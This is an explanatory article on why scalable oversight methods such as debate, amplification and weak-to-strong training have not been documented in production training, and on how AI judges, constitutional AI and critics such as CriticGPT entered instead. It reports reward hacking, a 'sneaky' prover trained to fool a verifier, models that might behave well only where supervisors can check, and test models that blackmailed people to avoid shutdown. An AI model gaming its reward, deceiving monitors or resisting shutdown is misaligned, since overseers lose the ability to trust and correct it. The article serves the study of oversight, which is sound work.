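# Why debate, amplification and weak-to-strong methods stayed out of production training

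## The methods and what counts as production use

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where they may outperform their human supervisors. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published four methods for addressing it: debate, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and weak-to-strong training. All four concern the training signal, which is the rewards or labels used in training to mark which outputs count as good. By late 2026, no frontier developer (one of the few companies that build the most capable models) had documented using any of them in production training, which produces the models released to users. Training on the verdicts of AI judges had become common by then.

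### RLHF and its weak point

All four methods respond to a limit of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the web, and all later training is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as the tool people most associate with rapid progress in post-training.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, shows the recipe. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors as labellers and went through three steps:

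1. The labellers wrote examples of good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The labellers ranked different outputs for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which output a labeller would prefer.
3. The model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model gave each answer a single number, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model so that the number went up. The model under adjustment is the policy.

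No person labels anything in step 3. The policy learns which answers are good or bad from the reward model, which learned it from the rankings in step 2. RLHF therefore depends on the accuracy of the evaluator who made those rankings. Suppose a labeller compares two explanations of a contract and prefers the fluent one, which is wrong. The reward model learns to score fluent errors highly, and the policy learns to write them. Collecting more rankings from the same labeller doesn't help, because the reward model gets better at predicting all of the labeller's choices, including the mistaken ones.

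The reward model may also mispredict what the labeller would have said, though more data can reduce this error. A policy tends to find such errors during training. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned instead of doing the task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a clear example from an Atari game, in which an agent was trained against a fixed reward model. The reward model's estimate of the agent's play kept rising while the real game score collapsed.

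Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call RLHF very effective as long as human evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. To illustrate the limit, they describe a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no reviewer could reliably check for honesty or safety. Variants of RLHF also depend on an evaluator. Some skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the preference data, but someone still has to state the preferences. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labeller with an AI model, so the training depends on that model's accuracy. The person or model whose verdict sets the reward is called the judge.

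### Debate

In debate, two AI players argue against each other, so the judge reads an opponent's case along with each answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes one round. Both players see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction to choose, for example, the player who said the most useful true thing. Each player earns reward for winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one can gain only at the other's expense.

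"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one player has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. A player who changes answers partway through, for example if Alice switches to Hawaii, loses. The judge never sees a full list of considerations about beaches, temperatures and prices. The debate follows one line through a tree of possible arguments that is too large to read, and the result is evidence about the whole tree only if both players choose their strongest argument at every turn.

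The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. If it does, a player who expects a capable opponent does best by telling the truth. The judge has to know who won an argument about the answer, which may depend on one small checkable point, whereas an RLHF labeller has to know whether the answer itself is good.

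The debate happens only during training, so a released model could answer users directly, without an opponent or a delay. People don't have to judge every debate, because a model trained on their verdicts can judge most of them.

Recent versions of debate differ considerably from the holiday example. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built on top of RLAIF at Google DeepMind, with no human judge. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles. As Alice it solves a mathematics problem, and as Bob it writes a short critique of the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both texts and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r, so if six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The rewards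 for both roles update the same policy, while the judge stays frozen. Bob is a critic, a model that looks for flaws in another model's output, and without this role the method would be ordinary RLAIF.

Experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and nobody opposes it.

### Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling

Iterated amplification drops the opponent and gives the human assistants. The method needs a person, H, and a model in training, X. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, write Amplify^H(X) for the team that consists of H and several copies of X. One cycle runs like this:

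1. H receives a question Q that is hard to answer directly. One of their examples is a question about the largest risks in implementing a design that fills a hundred pages.
2. H thinks of a subquestion that would help, and a copy of X answers it. H repeats this a fixed number of times.
3. H reads the subanswers and writes an answer, A.
4. X trains on pairs of Q and A, so that it learns to produce alone, in one go, what the team produced together.

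Then the cycle starts again with the improved X as the assistant. At first X answers at random, so it learns only the simple answers that H can give unaided. Once X can give those, H can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for X, and X then learns to answer the harder ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering a question with access to model M, and describes the loop as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. This second model generates most of the training data.

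The loop has no outside score for answers, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the human, H, splits questions and combines the partial answers. The method therefore needs questions that people can split. The 2018 experiments could not test whether people can split questions, because a hand-written algorithm played the human on five toy problems.

Recursive reward modelling keeps the reward model of RLHF and applies the same bootstrapping to evaluation. Leike and colleagues start with an agent A₁, trained on a task that a user can evaluate unaided. A₁ then helps the user evaluate a second agent, A₂, on a harder task, and in general Aₖ₋₁ helps train Aₖ. Their example is an agent that learns to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every reward would be too slow, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace character development and assess the prose's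 flow, and the user judges the book from their reports. Each helper's task is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train it by ordinary reward modelling.

Leike and colleagues call their method an instance of iterated amplification in which reward modelling replaces imitation. It assumes that, for many of the tasks that matter, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. It also assumes that the user's list of things to evaluate is complete, since an agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody evaluates. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by an early helper agent lead to larger ones in the agents trained later with its help.

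### Weak-to-strong training and the performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong training does not strengthen the supervisor. It trains a stronger model on the weaker supervisor's labels, errors included, in the hope that the model ends up better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argue that the model might do more than copy the errors, because it has probably already learned most of what the task requires from the large amount of text it was trained on. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether the code does what the user asked. On this view, instead of teaching the task, the labels only need to show the model which part of its knowledge to use.

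To test this they replaced the human supervisor with a small model, in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label fresh examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. They trained a large model on the small model's labels. Its accuracy is the result.
3. They trained the same large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from the weak performance to the ceiling that the result covers:

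PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60%, and a strong model scores 70% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that training on the weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones.

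The PGR doesn't measure how wide the gap was. With a supervisor at 60%, a ceiling at 62% and a result of 61%, the PGR is again 0.5, for a gain of one percentage point. The lower baseline also varies between papers. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, but they measure from a model trained by plain RLAIF rather than from the weak judge's own score. Their ceiling is a model trained on checked answers. The gain in accuracy was about two percentage points.

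### Three grades of use

"Was the method used?" can mean at least three things, and people who answer it differently often have different meanings in mind.

In *training use*, the method sets the reward or labels used to train a released model. The 2018 papers were aimed at this use, and the statement that no frontier developer has documented production use refers only to it. In *supporting use*, the method helps people evaluate outputs or tests a model, while something else sets the reward. *Research use* covers experiments run to produce findings, whatever models and machines they use.

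In a research experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, updating all its parameters. They used mathematics problems with known answers so that they could measure reward hacking, and they call the outcome an encouraging early step. The experiment counts as research use, and it doesn't show whether debate was used to train the Gemini that people use.

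The line between research and production use is easier to miss in a case from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues took a weak-to-strong technique that AI agents had found on small open models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training infrastructure. The gain was half a point, within the noise. This was research use because it produced a measurement, though it could fairly be described as weak-to-strong training on a production system.

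Supporting use can also be hard to classify. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) separates scalable oversight as a training method, which should make honesty the model's best policy, from oversight at inference time, which should catch false or harmful outputs when they appear. A company could run a critic over its model's answers every day without ever letting it affect a reward. It could also show the critic's notes to the labellers who rank outputs for RLHF. This is supporting use, because the labellers' rankings still set the reward. But AI systems that help people evaluate other AI systems are also the core of recursive reward modelling, so if the assisted rankings train a released model, someone could reasonably call this a first step of that method. The classification depends on how the labels were used, and published accounts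 don't always include that.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as scalable oversight. Some hold that an AI judge working from written principles already does, which would mean that scalable oversight has been in production for years.

### The puzzle and the evidence that bears on it

RLAIF puts a fallible judge in charge of the reward, and debate is a method for helping fallible judges. Kenton and colleagues expect that a previous-generation model will naturally come to judge the next one, and a judge weaker than its policy is where they find reward hacking at its worst. The need is plainest on fuzzy tasks, whose success no program can check, such as judging a research idea. There, according to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, developers rely substantially on expert labels, on ratings by language models, or on both. So developers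 adopted the fallible judge and, as far as the documents go, left out the methods for assisting it. Five explanations are in circulation:

- People can still check most of what current models produce, so ordinary RLHF and its relatives work well enough.
- The theory is unfinished: Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list assumptions that debate still needs, among them that a player cannot win with a false argument whose flaw nobody can find.
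- The gains are small or unreliable: Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped the judge in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.
- The engineering is costly: Kenton and colleagues report that debate took more training steps than their baseline and made the software more complex.
- OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, the group behind the weak-to-strong work.

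These are claims of different kinds, and no one type of evidence reaches all of them.

The evidence for what went into a released model is what developers publish, chiefly technical reports and system cards (the safety and capability reports that accompany a new model). A clear statement that a method was used would settle the matter. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because companies withhold a great deal about training. Even in a research paper, Kenton and colleagues say only that their training algorithm and dataset are proprietary. An outsider can therefore responsibly claim only that a method's use is "not documented". The evidence for why developers made a choice is mainly the word of researchers at the companies. These researchers have seen things that outsiders haven't, but they speak for themselves more often than for their employer, and some have a method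 of their own to defend.

A theorem about debate between perfect players does not show whether training produces players close to perfect, so Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, make that a separate claim for a developer to defend. They do not think anyone can yet build a strong safety argument on their safety case sketch.

Experiments on debate come in two main forms. In the more common one, a judge reads debates and the researchers count how often the verdict is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five such experiments with 507 people in total, and more than 40 with language models as judges. These experiments can show whether debate helps a judge today, but not how debaters would change after long training that rewards only winning. The second form tests this by training the debaters, as Kenton and colleagues did for one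 family of models on one kind of problem. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that in many studies the baseline is a consultant who is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so when debate does better, it is partly because the judge hears both sides instead of sometimes hearing only the wrong one.

Both forms need an answer key so that researchers can tell whether a verdict was right, which is why they work largely with mathematics, code, logic puzzles and reading questions. But a developer with an answer key can reward correct answers directly, without a debate, through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most of the evidence therefore comes from tasks where the methods have least to offer, and applying it to fuzzy tasks requires extrapolation. Weak-to-strong experiments also need correct labels, to measure the strong model's ceiling, and they use a small model to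 stand in for the human. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be much better at imitating human errors than today's large models are at imitating a small model's errors.

The training steps, memory and engineers' time that these methods require can be measured in principle, but the published figures come from research set-ups, not from a company's main pipeline. The evidence about the Superalignment team is chronological. It covers what the team was working on, what stopped when it disbanded, and whether companies without such a break adopted the methods.

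## How AI feedback entered the training of released models

AI judges entered the training of released models through a small change to RLHF. In 2022 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept its RLHF procedure but used a model instead of crowd workers for one kind of label, the choice of the less harmful of two answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) named the method after its constitution, a short list of written principles that the model applies when judging answers.

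Bai and colleagues wanted to be able to change the training objective without collecting human labels again. Anthropic's previous assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and once it had received an objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. It had learned this from crowd workers, who rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. Correcting it through RLHF would have required new instructions for the workers and a new set of labels, typically tens of thousands of them.

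### Constitutional AI in two stages

The method begins with a model that has gone through RLHF for helpfulness only, so it complies with most requests, including harmful ones. In one example from the paper, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model agrees and recommends an app. The first stage turns this exchange into a training example:

1. A pre-written instruction asks the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply. The model writes a critique: hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
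2. Another instruction asks the model to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The new reply advises strongly against the idea and warns of legal trouble.
3. The researchers put the revised reply directly after the user's request and drop everything in between. The result has the same format as the original exchange, so they can repeat the first two steps on it. They ran four rounds per prompt, each with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.
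4. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revised replies, along with ordinary helpful replies that keep it useful.

Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the rest.

Bai and colleagues found some reasonable critiques in samples from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies. Large models did almost as well when they skipped the critique and rewrote the reply directly. This stage does not reward critiques for being right, whereas debate training rewards a critic based on the judge's verdict.

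The second stage produces the AI labels. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model then reads the conversation, one principle and the two answers, laid out as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. One of the principles asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The researchers look at the probability that the feedback model assigns to each letter as its next word, and the label for option A is

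P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Suppose option A refuses the wifi request in one curt line, option B refuses and explains the legal risk, and the label for A is 0.3. The reward model then learns that B is probably better, by a moderate margin. These graded labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

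The reward model trained on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues describe the rest of the pipeline as "exactly the same as RLHF". People still wrote the principles, decided what counted as helpful, and judged the finished models.

Crowd workers who compared the finished models in conversation found the constitutional ones significantly less harmful than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison favoured the constitutional models, as Bai and colleagues partly acknowledge. They had told workers in these tests to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, but the human harmlessness labels dated from an earlier period when workers had favoured evasion. The human-feedback model was therefore judged by a different standard from the one it had learned. The result still shows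 that a model can learn the newer standard from a written principle.

### AI labels compared with human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested AI labels against human ones on equal terms, which Bai and colleagues had not done. Working at Google with its PaLM 2 models, they trained one set of policies on existing human preference labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The labelling model read each pair of answers in both orders, because language models tend to favour an answer for its position. Human evaluators then compared the policies with a baseline trained without reinforcement learning.

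| Task and measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | 73% | 71% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline | 64% | 63% | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

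In a direct comparison, evaluators preferred the AI-labelled policy's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time, neither significantly different from an even split. Both methods produced longer summaries than the baseline, which explained part of their advantage over it. Correcting for length lowered their summary win rates against the baseline to 61% for human labels and 59% for AI labels.

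The accuracy columns show how often each reward model agreed with people on pairs it had not seen. Reward models trained on AI labels agreed less often on all three tasks, yet the policies trained with them were as good or better. Lee and colleagues point out that the test favours reward models trained on human labels, because the test labels come from the same source. They conclude that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to its value in training. So a developer could use somewhat less accurate labels without making the product visibly worse.

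Lee and colleagues also tried direct RLAIF, which leaves out the reward model. Instead, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 while the policy is training. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and the researchers rescale it to lie between −1 and 1. This avoids a known weakness of reward models, which learn from the early policy's answers and become less reliable as training changes those answers. Evaluators preferred this version's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time. Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments use the same general setup.

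These experiments did not address the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve. In the main comparison, the judge (PaLM 2 Large) was much larger than the policy (PaLM 2 Extra-Small). A variant with a judge the same size as the policy still won 68% of summary comparisons with the baseline, but Lee and colleagues did not test a weaker judge. The tasks were also easy for an ordinary reader to assess by reading two short texts. The study therefore supports replacing a competent human labeller with a model, but gives little reason to trust a model's judgment where people could not have judged reliably.

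### Why the change was easy to make

A team that already ran RLHF could start using AI feedback by changing the source of one dataset, leaving the reward model and the reinforcement learning algorithm as they were. Debate, by comparison, needs a second player with its own reward, and iterated amplification needs a working procedure for splitting questions into parts.

AI labels also cost less than human ones. Lee and colleagues estimated about $0.06 for an AI label, based on GPT-4's prices at the time for two passes of roughly 900 tokens each. They estimated about $0.67 for a human label, based on Google Cloud's rate of 11 cents per 50 words for the 304 words a labeller would have to read. They left out the cost of training annotators, the higher cost of experts and the work of setting up the AI labeller. At those rates, labelling a set as large as Anthropic's 182,831 harmlessness comparisons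 would cost around $11,000 with AI and $122,000 with humans. A frontier developer can afford either sum, so the saving on a single set of labels probably mattered less than being able to make new sets quickly and often.

That freedom matters because a developer can change the policy's objective by editing text. Bai and colleagues found that models trained too long against the constitutional reward model became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most answers, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Among other remedies, they rewrote some principles so that the feedback model would stop choosing accusatory or over-reactive answers, and this seemed to help. With human labels, the same correction would have required new instructions for the labelers and another round of labeling.

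Lee and colleagues had the judge label the same summaries twice, once with a one-line instruction and once with detailed criteria and a request to reason first. They then trained a policy on each set of labels. The detailed instructions raised the labels' agreement with human preferences only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but evaluators preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues caution that one such experiment is too limited to generalize from. It does show why developers would put effort into the judge's instructions, since a small edit can noticeably change the trained model.

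Kenton and colleagues note that an AI judge also lets a developer add training environments without engineering a separate reward for each, and that it can weigh conflicting objectives. It can assess whether a refusal was too blunt, which a program can't do as easily as it can check whether a test passes. But the judge can get this wrong, which leaves room for reward hacking.

Developers could also introduce AI labels gradually. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reports that many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality, and it cites newer methods that combine plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data. Mixing the two does not automatically help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both kinds of label, the resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74%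 with human labels alone, a difference within the noise.

This explains how AI feedback could spread quickly. It is weaker evidence about why developers did not adopt debate or amplification, because they may have chosen AI feedback for being easy to install without considering the alternatives.

### What developers have written about released models

The research papers describe procedures in detail, but they don't establish which ones were used in released products. Anthropic has stated that it used constitutional AI during the reinforcement learning of its Claude 3 models, released in 2024, with principles based on sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights. It said it had also added a principle to encourage respect for disability rights.

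Later statements are shorter. In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes post-training in two sentences, which state the aim of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and name two techniques among "a variety". Anthropic repeated the wording in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2026, Anthropic named no technique in the training section of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners. It did the same in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's public *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Opus 5 adds one relevant phrase.

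| Document | Date | Wording | What it reveals about an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 system card | November 2025 | "reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning from AI feedback" | AI feedback was part of reinforcement learning |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 system card | February 2026 | The same | The same |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview system card | April 2026 | "an assistant whose behavior aligns with the values described in Claude's constitution" | Nothing in the training section |
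| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 system card | July 2026 | The same aim, after "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" | Nothing in the training section |
| Anthropic, training data summary for Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" | Either people or a model could have stated the preferences |

The entries for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are clear evidence that AI feedback was used in training, but they omit which answers the AI judge assessed, how much of the reward came from it, and whether it was stronger or weaker than the model being trained. Their wording would fit a judge that rated only refusals or one that rated most of the training data.

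The references to a constitution are harder to interpret because the word's meaning changed. In 2022 it meant 16 short principles that a feedback model applied to pairs of answers. By 2026 it meant a published document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the company aligns Claude by training it on documents in keeping with the constitution, chats that demonstrate constitutional answers to difficult questions, and a diverse set of environments. A model can learn from documents and example chats by imitation, without a judge that scores its answers. The aim stated for Mythos Preview and Opus 5 therefore doesn't establish that either model was trained with constitutional AI in the 2022 sense.

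*Teaching Claude why* reports that when Claude 4 was trained, the vast majority of Anthropic's alignment training was standard chat-based RLHF data. If "RLHF" here excludes AI labels, then AI feedback was a small part of that training as late as 2025. But Anthropic may be using the term more loosely, since constitutional AI and RLHF share everything after the labelling step.

Jan Leike of Anthropic, one of the researchers behind recursive reward modelling, gives one more specific example in *Alignment is not solved*. Several models from early 2025 would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down, a form of agentic misalignment. Leike writes that Anthropic addressed this with some supervised examples, some prompts for reinforcement learning and "synthetic reward modeling data", and that the behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on. Synthetic data usually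 means data that a model generated, so a reward model used for a released Claude probably learned in part from machine-made examples. Leike does not explain who or what chose the better answer in each example.

He also describes AI judges used outside the reward. Anthropic measures how well a production model behaves by having an auditing model put it into difficult scenarios and a separate judge model evaluate the transcripts. These evaluations have guided the company's work on fixes, so they count as supporting use.

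Other developers have also described training with AI judges: OpenAI in its rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment, DeepSeek in its use of constitutional AI for DeepSeek-V3, and Moonshot AI in the rubric-based self-critique it used for Kimi K2. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in 2026 that RLAIF "has the potential to become a dominant paradigm" for tasks without known answers, but their experiments, like those of Lee and colleagues, were research runs rather than the training of a Google product.

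### The missing record of scalable oversight

There is no comparable list for debate and the related methods. In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. They acknowledged progress in limited scenarios and cited earlier experiments on debate and consultancy by Kenton and others.

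The statement is a passing remark in a review of related work. The paper proposes that independent auditors question AI developers' staff to find out whether they understand what they are building. Its three authors are an independent researcher and two academics or policy researchers from outside the companies. The remark probably reflects what these informed outsiders knew of the literature rather than a systematic search. It is also true only if scalable oversight excludes training on an AI judge's verdicts, which the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 document.

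Anthropic names RLHF and AI feedback in the training sections of its model cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but names neither in those for Mythos Preview and Opus 5. At least part of the practice continued after the description changed in the spring of 2026. In both later cards, Anthropic writes that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", and the data summary for Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning. If a company can leave its best-known training method out of a training section, a reader can't infer much from the absence of debate there.

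A company's description of its training could also be too general to show which methods it used. A company that trained a released model with Kenton and colleagues' version of debate could truthfully write that it had used reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Similarly, a company that reports using "a variety of techniques including" two named ones may have used others.

Public scoring of transparency doesn't close these gaps. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models in December 2025, gave Anthropic a score of 1 for disclosing how it acquires data. The passage that earned the score, from the Claude 4 system card, lists sources such as the public internet, labelling services, paid contractors, users who had opted in, and data generated at Anthropic. A developer can meet that standard without saying whether its contractors ranked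 answers, wrote examples or checked an AI judge's work.

The lack of public reports is still moderate evidence against large-scale use of debate in production. Researchers who work on debate would gain from reporting that their method had trained a released model, and companies like to publicise safety techniques, as Anthropic did with constitutional AI. Large and lasting use would therefore involve many people with a reason to mention it. The lack of reports is only very weak evidence against a trial on one part of a model's training. It is no evidence about companies' motives, because a company that tested debate and rejected it would leave the same public record as one that never tried it.

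## Critics, verifiers and other partial uses

Parts of debate and recursive reward modelling have come closer to production than the complete methods. Of these parts, the critic has the longest record. Its comments can help people label training data, or a developer can turn its verdict directly into a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek have each worked on at least one of these uses. Nvidia has trained a released model with a procedure named after weak-to-strong training.

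### Critics for human labellers

OpenAI's work on critics began with short summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to answer questions about one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such answers. In one example, a narrator describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and at the end thanks "Minecraft Steve". The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

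Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques by imitating human examples. Labellers who could read a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers who worked alone. When people had written a summary to mislead, labellers with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often. The researchers saw no clear trend of larger models closing the gap between how well they recognise a flawed answer and how well they explain the flaw, so a critic may fail to mention a flaw that it could detect. They used the critiques for research and call the results a proof of concept.

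Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, explained how critics fit into recursive reward modelling. He sorted tasks into levels. People can evaluate level-two tasks only with help from an assistant trained on easier tasks. Writing a large code base is a level-two task because a reviewer will miss many bugs but can usually confirm a bug after a critic points to the line and gives an input that triggers it. At higher levels, the assistant does work that people can't check directly, and Leike said he didn't know how to tell which level a task is on. A model that could tell a task's level might behave well only on tasks its supervisors can check.

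OpenAI then built a critic for the code that ChatGPT writes. Training one is awkward because the people who grade the critiques may not know whether a complaint is correct. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, solved this by having contractors plant the bugs:

1. A contractor edited a subtle bug into a model-written answer and described it as if they had caught it in code review.
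2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. The same contractor ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description. They knew where the bug was, so they could see which critiques had caught it.
4. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic, CriticGPT, to score well on it.

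When critics were trained on code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred their critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on such code. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. The human reviewers came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent around 50 minutes on each example.

The results on naturally occurring bugs are harder to interpret. McAleese and colleagues report in their abstract that contractors preferred model critiques to human critiques in 63% of cases. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the same 63% as a preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT. The figure isn't safe to use for either comparison until someone reconciles the two accounts.

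CriticGPT also raised many false alarms. It complained about trivial points and about bugs that didn't exist far more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

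A larger modifier leads to critiques with more complaints. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best labels for RLHF. Finding out would have required collecting separate data and training a separate model at each setting, which they considered prohibitively expensive. Contractors working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone, and other contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people more than 60% of the time.

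One test came close to production. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large subset of ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that a first labeller had rated "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second labeller rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. CriticGPT both selected the answers for review and pointed out what to look for. A company could benefit from either, but we can't tell from these figures how much the critiques improved anyone's judgment.

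McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on labels made with CriticGPT's help, so their published experiments count as research use. They assumed that labellers who catch more bugs will produce a better policy, but noted that this could fail because a critic may have consistent biases of its own, which would then enter the labels.

In June 2024, OpenAI announced that it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT-like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline". The announcement does not establish that OpenAI ever used critic-assisted labels to train a released model. If it did, this would be supporting use, and McAleese and colleagues themselves call critiques the first step of recursive reward modelling.

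In another research use, Google DeepMind has studied a different assistant for its human raters, which one of its researchers described in the talk *Scalable Oversight*. The assistant uses a search tool to check the facts in a model's answer and writes a report for the rater. It checks facts better than the raters but worse than experts, and the aim is for raters and assistant together to match the experts. The team's main difficulty was getting raters to trust the assistant the right amount. Its help can raise their average accuracy but make them less accurate than they would have been alone when the assistant is wrong. Such over-trust could give the labels the consistent biases that McAleese and colleagues warn about. Raters can also disbelieve a correct report. At the time of the talk, the team was comparing ways to present the evidence, including a debate format with reasons for opposing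 verdicts, but had no concrete results to share.

### Verifiers that set the reward

A verifier is a model that judges whether an answer is correct. Unlike CriticGPT, it can set the reward without a person. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers used a verifier to make solutions easier to check. They had found that a model rewarded only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems wrote increasingly unintelligible solutions. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

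Their training method is a game between a small verifier and a large model, the prover, which receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one should write incorrect solutions that convince it. In the version that worked best, the researchers subtracted the average verifier score for a batch of solutions from each solution's own score. Call the difference v. The reward is then:

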